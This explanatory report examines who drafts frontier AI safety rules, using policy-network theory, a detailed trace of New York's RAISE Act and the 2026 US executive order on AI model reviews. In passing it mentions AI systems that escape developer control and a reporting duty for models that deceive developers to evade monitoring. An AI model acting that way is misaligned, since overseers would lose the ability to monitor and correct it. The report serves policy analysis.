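# Who Shapes Frontier AI Safety Rules: Officials, Agencies and Advisers in the Drafting Process

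## How a frontier AI rule takes shape, and who can take part

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawmakers usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them, the developer's revenue, or what the models can do in tests. A frontier AI safety rule is a law, order, code or formal voluntary framework that aims to prevent severe harm from such models, such as help with a biological weapon, a large cyberattack, or a system that escapes its developer's control. Much AI regulation falls outside this definition. A rule on biased hiring software, for example, addresses a different harm and mostly applies to different companies.

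Most alternatives to a frontier AI rule have been discarded before legislators vote on it or a president signs it. Political scientists call this earlier stage policy formulation. It runs from the point where a problem reaches the political agenda to the formal decision, and during it people devise, compare, word and discard options. In *Policy Networks*, a review of research on policy-making in the European Union, Peterson (2003) assumes that governments bear the final responsibility for policy, but that a wider group, partly outside government, bargains over the choices and narrows them before elected politicians decide. If this also holds for frontier AI, the people worth identifying are those who controlled the text before the vote.

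### The menu of options

Most frontier rules combine a few of the following:

- Published safety plans: the developer writes down how it will find and limit severe risks, and makes the document public.
- Incident reports: the developer tells an authority, within a deadline, when something dangerous has happened.
- Pre-release testing: the developer or a government body checks a model for dangerous capabilities before customers get it.
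- Outside audits: an independent auditor examines whether the developer did what it promised.
- Licensing: nobody may train or release a model above a certain line without official permission.
- Liability: people who suffer harm from a model can sue its developer.
- Powers to halt a model: an authority can order the developer to delay, restrict or withdraw it.

Plans and reports mean some paperwork for a developer and perhaps some embarrassment. Licensing and halting powers let an official keep a model off the market, so adding or removing one of them fundamentally changes a draft. Small edits can matter as much. Many rules contain a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which the duties apply. Raising it tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, can release a company from every duty in the text without changing the wording of any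 of them.

### Four steps, and then the same four again

Formulation divides roughly into four steps. The first is appraising the problem, when officials and advisers decide what could go wrong, how likely it is and what counts as evidence. Their answers already favour some options. Tests before release look like the natural remedy if the main danger is that terrorists will misuse a model, but they come too late if it is that developers will lose control of a model inside their own buildings.

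The next step is consulting, in which the people in charge ask others for their views, publicly through a call for comments or privately in meetings. The third step is drafting, in which someone turns preferences into sentences that a regulator or a court can apply. The lead drafter is the official, office or legislator who controls the working text and so decides which comments become amendments. The last step is settling the text, in which everyone whose consent the rule needs (other ministries, a coalition partner, a governor, sometimes the companies that are supposed to sign a voluntary code) bargains over the final wording and gives up some options in exchange for agreement.

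In practice the steps overlap, and their order can be misleading. Richardson's *Government, Interest Groups and Policy Change* (2000) describes how Margaret Thatcher's governments in Britain kept consulting interest groups, but often only after ministers had rewritten the basis of the policy. "Consultation yes, but after what and on whose terms?" Richardson asks. The same question applies to any call for comments on AI, because one conversation before drafting begins may change a rule more than ten thousand replies to a finished draft.

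Formulation continues after a law passes. Legislators leave details open, such as what a safety plan must contain, how to count training computation, and which incidents are serious enough to report. Officials settle these later in implementing rules (decrees, codes, standards and guidance), each of which goes through its own appraisal, consultation, drafting and settlement. The people involved are usually different, because a ministry, an agency or a standards committee now does the drafting instead of the legislators.

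That gives those who lost the first round another chance. Richardson shows that interest groups that keep losing in one setting look for another "venue" where they can influence the same policy. In the 1970s, British environmental groups were outside the small circle of groups close to the transport ministry. They joined local protesters at public inquiries into individual highways, and used the inquiries to recast road building in public debate as a problem rather than a solution. Well-connected groups can also change venues. A company that could not remove a testing duty from a statute can still try to get a lenient definition of "testing" into the implementing code.

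### Who takes part, and what each controls

The more the other participants need from someone, the more influence that person or organization has. Peterson, following the British political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes, writes that members of a policy network may depend on one another for resources such as money, expertise and legitimacy. For frontier AI, these resources also include access to the models and the legal power to block a proposed text.

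Heads of government decide whether a rule gets attention and time in the government's programme. They can overrule a ministry, and in some systems they can issue an order themselves or refuse to sign a bill. Because a president or prime minister has few hours for AI, a handful of little-known staff hold much of this power in practice.

Ministries have the lawyers, budget and established procedures for making rules, and they normally write the implementing detail too. Which ministry leads matters because a technology or industry ministry, unlike an interior ministry, also has to promote the companies it is drafting duties for. Security agencies contribute threat assessments that most other participants are not allowed to read and so cannot dispute. Safety institutes are government bodies that test frontier models and advise on their risks, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center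 for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They have test results and staff who can interpret them. An institute that only advises has no vote on the options, but its staff can tell a minister that a proposed test does not work yet, which may be enough to get the test dropped.

Legislators vote on bills, committee chairs often control when those bills are considered, and their staff write most of the text. Advisory commissions have no power to decide anything, but a commission that reports before drafting begins can supply the definitions and the list of options that the drafter works from.

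Companies own the models and the records of how they behaved, and employ many of the engineers who understand them. Peterson observes that the EU, despite its legal reach, is very short of resources and relies heavily on private assets and expertise. A government that wants to regulate frontier models has the same problem to a greater degree. Companies can also threaten to withhold a product, move or sue. Academics can offer evidence from outside the industry, though many need a company's cooperation to get it. Campaign groups bring public attention and sometimes a ready-made bill. They have the least to withhold, so they depend most on others to let them take part.

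Any of these participants matters far more at a veto point, a stage where one person or body can stop or rewrite a text.

### Closed and open drafting

In 1978 the American political scientist Hugh Heclo argued that the usual picture of Washington, in which an "iron triangle" of an agency, a congressional subcommittee and an interest group ran each field of policy, was badly incomplete. In a passage that Richardson quotes, he wrote that observers who look for the powerful few overlook the many "whose webs of influence provoke and guide the exercise of power". Heclo called these webs issue networks and used welfare policy as his example. Their members consider one another well informed, or at least "needing to be answered", and together they refine issues, debate evidence and work out alternatives, seldom in a controlled or well-organized way. On this account, a person belongs to the network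 because the others feel obliged to reply, whatever office that person holds. Heclo was uneasy about these networks because the specialists in them were working on issues well before the public had heard of them.

British scholars had been describing a much tighter group, the policy community. In a 1992 definition that Richardson reproduces, Rhodes and David Marsh say that its relationships are stable, its membership is continuous and highly restrictive, its members depend on one another because they share the job of delivering the policy, and it keeps apart from other networks and from the general public, including Parliament. They put the policy community at one end of a range and the issue network at the other. An issue network has many participants, who come and go, have unequal resources and agree on few assumptions. To place a real network on the range, Peterson asks whether the same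 people dominate over time, whether outsiders can get in, and how heavily the members rely on each other's resources. A tight community can act together and steer the agenda, which is much harder for a loose network.

Closed drafting, then, falls near the policy-community end of the range, and open drafting falls near the other. Peterson complains that some writers use "policy community" for everybody with an interest in a sector, which is nearly the opposite of what Rhodes and Marsh meant. He also concedes that there is no agreed theory of policy networks that anyone could use to predict a result. The range is a way of describing a drafting process, and the description still has to be checked against what happened to the text.

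The idea of a policy community also fits frontier AI imperfectly. Such a community takes years to form, and most governments began considering rules for frontier models only in the 2020s. A small group can also draft rules in private without belonging to a policy community. According to Richardson, Thatcher's ministers set agendas to which even established insiders such as the British Medical Association could only react. A president's staff can likewise shut out both companies and campaigners. Grant Jordan, whom Richardson also quotes, held that a group without shared views is not a community, however small it is. The difference matters because insiders who share views would not think of proposing some options, whereas an option left out because the one office in control dislikes it may return with the next minister.

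### When officials turn to experts

Some participants get in because the officials do not understand the problem. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, gave the standard account. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognized expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members have in common

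1. values that give them a reason to act,
2. beliefs about what causes the problems in their domain, and hence about which policies would lead to which outcomes,
3. standards for judging whether a claim to knowledge is valid, and
4. a policy project, a set of practices that they direct at those problems in the belief that people will be better off for it.

Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their own interests are. They need an account of how some physical or social process works and what would follow from acting on it, rather than guesses about what other governments intend. They ask specialists, whose answers also bring in a wider worldview. If members of the specialist community then take posts inside the administration, their influence can outlast the original request. Haas's contributors found this pattern in negotiations on the ozone layer, whaling,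 nuclear arms control and other issues. Experts framed the issue first, which helped bring about the outcomes they preferred and exclude others.

Frontier AI easily meets the condition of uncertainty. It is less clear whether it has an epistemic community, because Haas's second requirement is hard to meet. Researchers disagree openly about how likely severe harm is and what would cause it, so "the AI experts" as a whole do not qualify, although a particular circle of advisers may. Peterson's account is more usable. In it, several epistemic communities compete for control of the same policy network, alongside "advocacy coalitions", which are alliances of activists and officials who share a belief system and push for change over a decade or more. On this account, a government that chooses an adviser is already choosing among policy options.

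Haas concluded from John Ikenberry's study of economic planning after the Second World War, in the same issue, that the experts' agreement could take hold only in areas removed from political turmoil. He also insisted that members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists, but Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had looked narrowly at groups of scientists. That focus would be a serious limitation in studying AI rules, since lawyers and former officials can form such a community as readily as machine-learning researchers can.

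### Options that never reach a draft

Unlike the options discussed so far, some are never put forward. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defines nondecision-making as the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's dominant values, myths, institutions and procedures. Its example comes from a study of a small American town, called Springdale in the study. The school administrators there had real grievances but did not raise them, because they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled its affairs by unanimous vote and that few professionals held leading posts.

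This differs from deciding to do nothing. When a legislator strikes licensing out of a bill, the decision can be seen by comparing the two versions, but when an aide leaves licensing out of the first version because "it would never fly," there is no earlier version to compare. Bachrach and Baratz borrow a related idea, the rule of anticipated reactions, from Carl Friedrich. Under this rule, a president who sends Congress only the bills it will like may see them all pass and still have no power over Congress. Similarly, a drafter whose text passes unchanged may have made all the concessions beforehand.

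Bachrach and Baratz concede that nobody can observe a nondecision itself, but hold that an observer can see the latent issue and the values and procedures that suppress it. *Nondecisions and Power*, a 1975 article, objects that their approach does not help empirical work and merely encourages a concern for the minutiae of political action. Latent issues are easier to identify for frontier AI than they were in Springdale, because several governments have been writing rules on the same models at about the same time. If an option appears in one country's law or a commission's report but in no draft elsewhere, anyone can identify it as latent. Its absence from the other drafts does not prove that someone suppressed it, because the drafters may have considered it and thought it foolish.

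Even a visible deletion doesn't show why it was made, but the same article distinguishes three possible reasons. Suppose an official drops an audit requirement after meeting with a developer. Bachrach and Baratz would call the relation power if the official feared a sanction, such as the company's withdrawal from the country. They would call it authority if the developer's argument seemed reasonable by the official's own values, and influence if the official found the argument weak but deferred to people of high standing. The text changes identically in all three cases, and Bachrach and Baratz admit that the only way to tell them apart is to observe in detail why people acted as they did.

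### Five questions for every case

Drafting in Washington, Brussels, London, Beijing, Seoul and Tokyo differs in almost every formal respect, but the same five questions apply to each.

1. Who led the drafting? The answer is the person or office that controlled the working text, who may not be the politician whose name is on it.
2. Who advised? This takes in formal commissions and safety institutes as well as the people whom the drafter telephoned.
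3. Who could comment, and on what? A chance to comment on a set of questions is worth something different from a chance to comment on finished clauses.
4. Who could block? Each veto point counts, including those that nobody used, since drafters write with them in mind.
5. Which options did the drafters add or drop along the way, and which familiar ones did they never write down?

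## How to trace a rule to the people who shaped it

Nobody can answer those five questions from a finished law alone, because it doesn't show which options were dropped or who dropped them. Tracing a rule means comparing its versions and then looking for the people who could have caused each change.

1. Collect every version of the text: drafts that leaked or that the drafter circulated for discussion, the version introduced, each amended version, the one signed, and the implementing rules. Date each one and note who had it at the time.
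2. List the options in each version, including thresholds and definitions, and mark where each option enters, weakens or disappears.
3. Attach names to the changes, using sponsor lists, appointments, registers of meetings, lobbying disclosures, comment files and freedom-of-information releases.
4. Test each attribution. Did the person act before the change? Does the new wording match something that person wrote or asked for? Has anyone denied it, and what exactly did they deny? What else could have produced the same text?
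5. Rate how open the process was, by who got in, at what stage, whether the public could read the text at the time, and whether the people in charge gave reasons.

The third step takes most of the work, because the records are incomplete and each kind is weaker evidence than it seems. A sponsor list identifies politicians who put their names to a bill. The New York Senate bill discussed below had one sponsor when it was introduced and thirteen on the version that passed, and some of the other twelve may not have changed any of the text. Lobbyists in New York must disclose which bill they are working on, but not whether they support or oppose it. *New Yorkers Don't Know if Lobbyists Support or Oppose Bills* (2026), a briefing from Reinvent Albany, which campaigns for open government, contrasts this with Colorado, Montana, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where lobbyists must disclose their position.

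Freedom-of-information requests can fail to produce the most useful records. A reporter for San Francisco Public Press asked for records of industry contacts about SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law. The bill's sponsor did not respond, and officials in the legislature declined to release anything. State law exempts lawmakers' correspondence from disclosure.

With records like these, it helps to grade each attribution as established, likely or open. An attribution is established if a document or a named participant confirms it and the versions of the text are consistent with it. It is likely if several independent clues support it but nobody in a position to know has confirmed it. Otherwise it is open, even if it sounds plausible.

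### New York's RAISE Act, version by version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a good case to practise on because many of its drafts became public. Alex Bores, a State Assembly member with a master's degree in computer science, wrote it with Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the same bill in the State Senate.

Consultation on the RAISE Act began well before the bill was introduced. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, Bores gave the leading AI companies one draft in about autumn 2024 and another that December. He said some replied in detail, while others, including Californian venture capital groups, chose not to.

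Early in 2025 a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* saw an unpublished draft and described it in an article that Government Technology republished as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. The draft lacked several parts of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, including a new regulatory board and a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. Bores told Pluribus News, in *N.Y. lawmaker set to unveil AI safety bill*, that he had removed the most controversial provisions to answer SB 1047's critics. This is an example of the rule of anticipated reactions that the drafter, unusually, acknowledged.

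The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as Gounardes introduced it on 27 March 2025, required yearly outside audits and protected whistleblowers. The version that both houses passed on 12 June dropped both provisions. It also replaced fines based on a share of the developer's spending on training computation with fixed sums, which were lower for any developer that had spent more than $200 million. For a first violation, a company that had spent $1 billion would have faced a fine of up to $50 million under the March text and up to $10 million under the June text.

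A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators pass "chapter amendments", a second bill that changes the first. On 9 December Governor Kathy Hochul's office sent the sponsors a redline, a marked-up text that crossed out the entire bill and substituted wording close to SB 53. David Dayen, executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported its terms: 15 days to report an incident, a maximum penalty of $1 million for any violation, and no ban on releasing dangerous models. After ten days of bargaining, Hochul signed the June bill on 19 December on condition that legislators pass the agreed changes. They introduced the amendment in January, and she signed it on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) records. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

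The figures below come from the bill texts.

| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Agreed December 2025, amended 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers under the main duties | Over $100m spent on training compute | Over $100m spent on training compute | Over $500m annual revenue |
| Maximum penalty, first / later violation | 5% / 15% of compute cost | $10m / $30m | $1m / $3m |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
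| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | Yes | No |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general; Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |

All three versions start from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The switch from spending to revenue matters most for companies that train large models before they sell much. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that people in the field believe is doing this. The change is slightly smaller than it looks in the table, because the final law requires every developer above 10^26 operations to report incidents, whatever its revenue. But the attorney general can seek the fines in the table only from developers with revenue above $500 million.

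The row on deadlines leaves out a bigger change, which is to what counts as a reportable incident. In the June text printed by the New York State Senate, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. In the Senate's text of the amendment, the theft counts only if death or bodily injury results, so the 72-hour deadline applies less often. The amendment requires a report without any injury in one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring and this materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

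The final version also dropped a court's power to stop a developer. The June bill let the attorney general ask for an injunction, but the final section on violations provides only for fines. The final version also added duties that a reader looking only for deletions would miss. Large developers must now file a statement naming their main owners, pay for the new office, and send that office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

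Working from the legal texts is safer than relying on summaries, even good ones. For example, the comparison in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) includes the newly agreed penalties but uses the June bill's harm threshold of 100 casualties, which the amendment changed to more than fifty.

### Testing the attributions

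People who trace rules tend to go wrong by relying on one anonymous source, believing whoever claims credit, or mistaking access for influence. Someone tracing the RAISE Act could make any of these mistakes.

The first reports of the redline relied on anonymous sources. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cited two people who had read it, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) also cited unnamed readers. Lapowsky's sources disliked the redline, which gave them a motive to leak it, and several articles may rely on the same two people. Better evidence came later, when Bloomberg Government viewed the proposed text itself for *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025). In January, Gounardes confirmed on the record to San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted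 on California's approach: "We could not get them to see our point of view on that." The same outlet found that the industry-friendly provisions in the amendment match California's wording by about 95%. Together, this evidence establishes that Hochul's office brought in the California text.

Almost everyone claimed credit for the result. Hochul wrote that New York was setting the national standard. The sponsors' press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), presented the agreed terms as improvements on California's law and did not mention that the governor had replaced most of their bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had campaigned for the bill, applauded a victory over "Big Tech". The industry association Tech:NYC (2025) thanked Hochul for aligning New York with California.

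The evidence partly supports the sponsors' claim. Between the redline and the final law, the reporting deadline went back from 15 days to 72 hours, and the maximum penalty for repeat violations rose from $1 million to $3 million. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) also credits legislators with the duty to report an incident that a developer reasonably believes has happened. That duty was in their June bill but not in Hochul's proposal, so they probably won it back. It is harder to tell who was responsible for the new office, which was not in the June bill and has no equivalent in California's law. Gounardes pointed to it as an achievement, but he was one of the negotiators, so his claim needs support from another source.

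Access is the hardest to judge because both sides had so much of it. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) reported that two groups turned to the governor after failing to stop the bill in the legislature: NetChoice, a technology trade association, and the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs. Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising. Leading the Future, a political committee with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Bores, a candidate for Congress. Ron Conway, an investor who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC both held fundraisers for Hochul.

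On the other side, Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought her nearly $250,000. The Tech Oversight Project publicized a letter in which more than 150 parents urged her to sign the bill without changes. San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators about the bill, 73 of them in favour.

Dayen concludes that Hochul sided with the technology interests, and the evidence partly supports this. A Tech:NYC representative had told *The New York Times* that the association wanted a bill closer to California's law, which is what Hochul proposed. But Lapowsky's sources said that her redline went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the association had preferred some of the RAISE Act's own language. Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025) reported that Andreessen Horowitz was backing a campaign for a veto, but Hochul did not veto the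 bill.

One of Lapowsky's sources had a gut feeling that the political committee had scared the governor. The timing counts somewhat against this theory because the advertisement came out in the same week as the redline, although the press had been reporting the committee's plan to defeat Bores since late November. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect government decisions, but any governor's office would say that, so the denial is weak evidence. It also leaves open the possibility that lobbyists simply persuaded her.

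There are other explanations too. President Trump was about to sign an executive order against state AI laws, and critics of the RAISE Act complained of a patchwork of state rules. Copying duties that the companies already had to meet in California was an easy way to answer those critics. Hochul herself gave a different reason, writing in her approval message that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

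That resembles an objection from Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who called the bill "overly broad/unclear", Dazed reported. Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). But companies make this complaint about most new regulation, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Hochul took the objection from him. Companies and investors did push for a weaker law or none, and Hochul's office did impose a weaker one, but it is still unclear whether she feared their money, accepted their arguments or had her own reasons.

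The legislature made some of the cuts before the bill reached the governor, removing the audits and the whistleblower protections between March and June. California legislators also took outside audits out of SB 53, but they did so in the weeks before that bill passed in September, too late to have been New York's model. The printed versions of the RAISE Act show the deletion but not who asked for it, so blaming the industry would be a guess.

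### How open was it?

The rating differs sharply from one stage to the next. Before introduction, Bores chose who saw the drafts, and he included the leading companies. From March to June, anyone could read the bill and write to legislators about it, and the sponsors explained their aims publicly. This was the open part of the process, although nobody had to give a reason for dropping the audits.

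In the closed December stage, the governor's staff, the two sponsors and legislative leaders negotiated for ten days over a document that the public knew only through leaks. The agreed wording appeared in January, after Hochul had signed, and she gave her reasons in a short memo. The group was small, but it was hardly a policy community, since the two sides disagreed about the law's purpose.

The new office in the Department of Financial Services may still write regulations to implement the law and consider further reporting and publication duties.

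## United States: the White House and the federal agencies

The main federal rule on frontier AI is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the agencies under him. He can issue one without a vote and doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments, whereas New York's governor had to bargain over the RAISE Act with the legislators who had passed it. Only the president can formally block an order before it is signed, so a person who can telephone him on the morning of the ceremony may have more influence than officials who have spent weeks on the text.

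### From the Mythos alarm to a draft

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to roughly 50 organizations but did not release it to the public. Mythos can find and exploit serious flaws in software, and officials saw that an attacker could use such a tool against banks or government networks. One senior official compared it to a red warning light flashing wildly, and for several days officials called one another around the clock. These details come from a *Wall Street Journal* story of 16 September, which the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News (聯合新聞網) summarized in *白宮AI內鬥曝光！* ("White House AI infighting exposed").

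Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried that AI-led attacks could wreak havoc on the banking system, according to the same story, which Mint republished. He wanted the government to examine powerful models before release, as did White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber defence from the White House. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, wanted the government to do less. He had been Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March, when he moved to co-chair the president's technology advisory council. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* notes that he remained financially tied to a venture capital firm with large stakes in both industries.

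The administration was considering a compulsory review, according to reports from 4 May mentioned in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Lennett (2026) recalls in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials talked publicly of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve a drug before anyone can sell it. By 21 May the draft was voluntary and contained a sentence ruling out any licensing requirement. Someone had therefore dropped the strongest option in about two and a half weeks, before the public quarrel over the order began, but it is still unclear who.

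It is also unclear who controlled the wording. The *Journal* describes a White House team that negotiated for months and consulted various industry executives. The *Washington Post*, as retold in Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, reports weeks of negotiation, which fits better if Mythos prompted the work. Cairncross, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios and White House staff secretary Will Scharf briefed Sacks on the draft, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. All three evidently had the text, but the briefing doesn't show which of them led the drafting or what Kratsios and Scharf wanted from it.

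The draft's clause giving the Treasury a leading role in safety reviews is easier to attribute. It surprised people because the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) normally handle these reviews. Bessent is the likely source, because he feared for the banks and his own department stood to gain.

Companies argued mostly about how early the government should get access to their strongest models. The draft asked developers to provide access up to 90 days before public release, and some companies pushed to cut this to 14, as The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the order. People outside the government and the consulted companies could read the draft only because it leaked.

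### The cancelled signing

Trump was due to sign the order in the Oval Office on 21 May. The White House had invited the heads of the largest technology companies, and some were already travelling when he called the ceremony off. He said the order "could have been a blocker". He told reporters that he didn't like what he had seen in the text and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China, as Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*.

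According to the *Post*, Sacks at first signalled that he could accept the draft and began raising objections only late on Wednesday night. Politico, citing a senior White House official, reported that he called Trump on Thursday morning without telling anyone, including his own staff. The *Post*, citing three people familiar with the matter, reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also called Trump.

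Musk called this false. He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta said that Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterwards. Phone records could show when these conversations took place, but nobody has published any.

By the scale used for New York, Sacks likely made the decisive call. Several newsrooms reported it, and the *Journal* later added that Wiles had told others about it, but no named participant has confirmed it on the record. The officials who had lost the argument also had a reason to blame him. It is unclear whether Musk or Zuckerberg spoke to Trump in time to influence him. Sources also disagree about who said that week that the order was just something "doomers" wanted. The Decoder attributes the remark to a government official who spoke to Axios, while Lennett attributes it to Sacks.

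According to the reports, Sacks and the executives told Trump that a voluntary review would be mandatory in practice, because companies would fear the consequences of releasing a model without it. Sacks also said that reviews could delay small updates to existing models and that a later administration could use the system as a weapon. White House officials replied that the order covered only frontier models and would not bind a future president anyway.

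A future president could write a new order, but that reply is weaker than it sounds, because making an existing system of tests, staff and agreements compulsory is much easier than building one. Sacks made roughly this point on his podcast, where he accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to set up permanent machinery in Washington. He also accepted there that the concern about Mythos was legitimate and that the country needed defences, but he objected to government approvals because Anthropic and other companies were already keeping such models from the public.

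### What the signed order settled

Wiles and Bessent pressed Trump to reconsider, and twelve days after the cancellation he signed a smaller version of the order. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* calls the signed version significantly pared back, while Lennett describes the May draft as nearly identical to it. Both descriptions are fair, because most of the wording stayed the same and the biggest change was to a number.

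| | Under discussion, early May | Draft for 21 May | Signed 2 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Compulsory review considered | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access | Not reported | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Counted back from | Not reported | Public release | Release to "other trusted partners" |
| Licensing | Talk of an "FDA for AI" | Ruled out | Ruled out |

As the licensing row shows, the draft that Trump refused to sign already barred anyone from reading the order as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", in almost the same words as the final version. Sacks may have secured a shorter review when he telephoned in May, but licensing had been dropped before then.

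The cut from 90 days to 30 is also hard to measure because the two periods end at different events. Trusted partners are organizations, such as banks or operators of power networks, that get a model before everyone else. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a small group and was still widening that group, to about 200 organizations, on the day Trump signed the order. A developer that releases a model this way could let the government see it 30 days before the first partners and many months before the public. The order is unclear about when the 30 days begin for a developer that releases a model directly to the public. In either case, 30 days is the maximum, and a developer can offer fewer days or none without breaking any rule.

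Mondaq interprets the number as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. This is plausible because it falls between 90 and the 14 that some companies wanted. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying a release. He also wrote that he and other participants in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities. His statement shows that he helped shape the revision. But the order omits this condition and leaves the threshold to officials, so the condition will apply only if they remember the discussions as he does.

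Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to do two things in consultation with Cairncross, Kratsios and NIST.

- They had to build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and fix the score at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.
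- They had to design a voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under it a company can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners.

The second item gives companies a role in drafting the implementing rules, which the order gives to no one else outside government.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to security against threats like cyberattacks. That shift occurred because officials were reacting to a model that broke into software and wrote the order to address that problem.

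The order also put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. According to the briefing, the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

### CAISI and the security agencies

The government already had a safety institute, CAISI. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, but its main work barely changed. It still looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, under voluntary agreements with companies.

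On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Musk's AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had held since 2024. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release, if necessary in classified settings and with specialists from other agencies. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets the testers see what the model can do when it isn't refusing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the announcement.

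In April Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to become director of CAISI. Four days after he took over, the White House forced him out. The *Post* reported that officials worried about his ties to Anthropic. The administration was in open dispute with the company, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in March after it refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. Chris Fall replaced Burns. CAISI's technical knowledge of frontier models comes largely from people who have worked at the companies, so barring former employees of a disfavoured company from leading it would exclude many of the best-qualified candidates.

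In the week after Trump signed the order, the *Journal* reported that officials, including Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The story, republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (Hindustan Times), adds that the White House had already made CAISI take down an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. CAISI continued testing models internally.

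Some officials read the instruction as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for control of model evaluation. They complained that the order assigned a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The order's text gives them some support, since it provides for consultation with NIST but leaves the decision on covered models to the NSA. A national security memorandum that Trump issued on 5 June also names security officials, but not CAISI, in its section on AI threats. The White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

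OpenAI defended CAISI and called for it to get more resources and responsibilities. Regulated companies don't usually ask for a stronger regulator, but OpenAI had worked with CAISI for two years, and the alternative was a review by security officials who might judge a model too risky and slow its release. CAISI could share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts told the *Journal* that the security agencies were unlikely to do the same.

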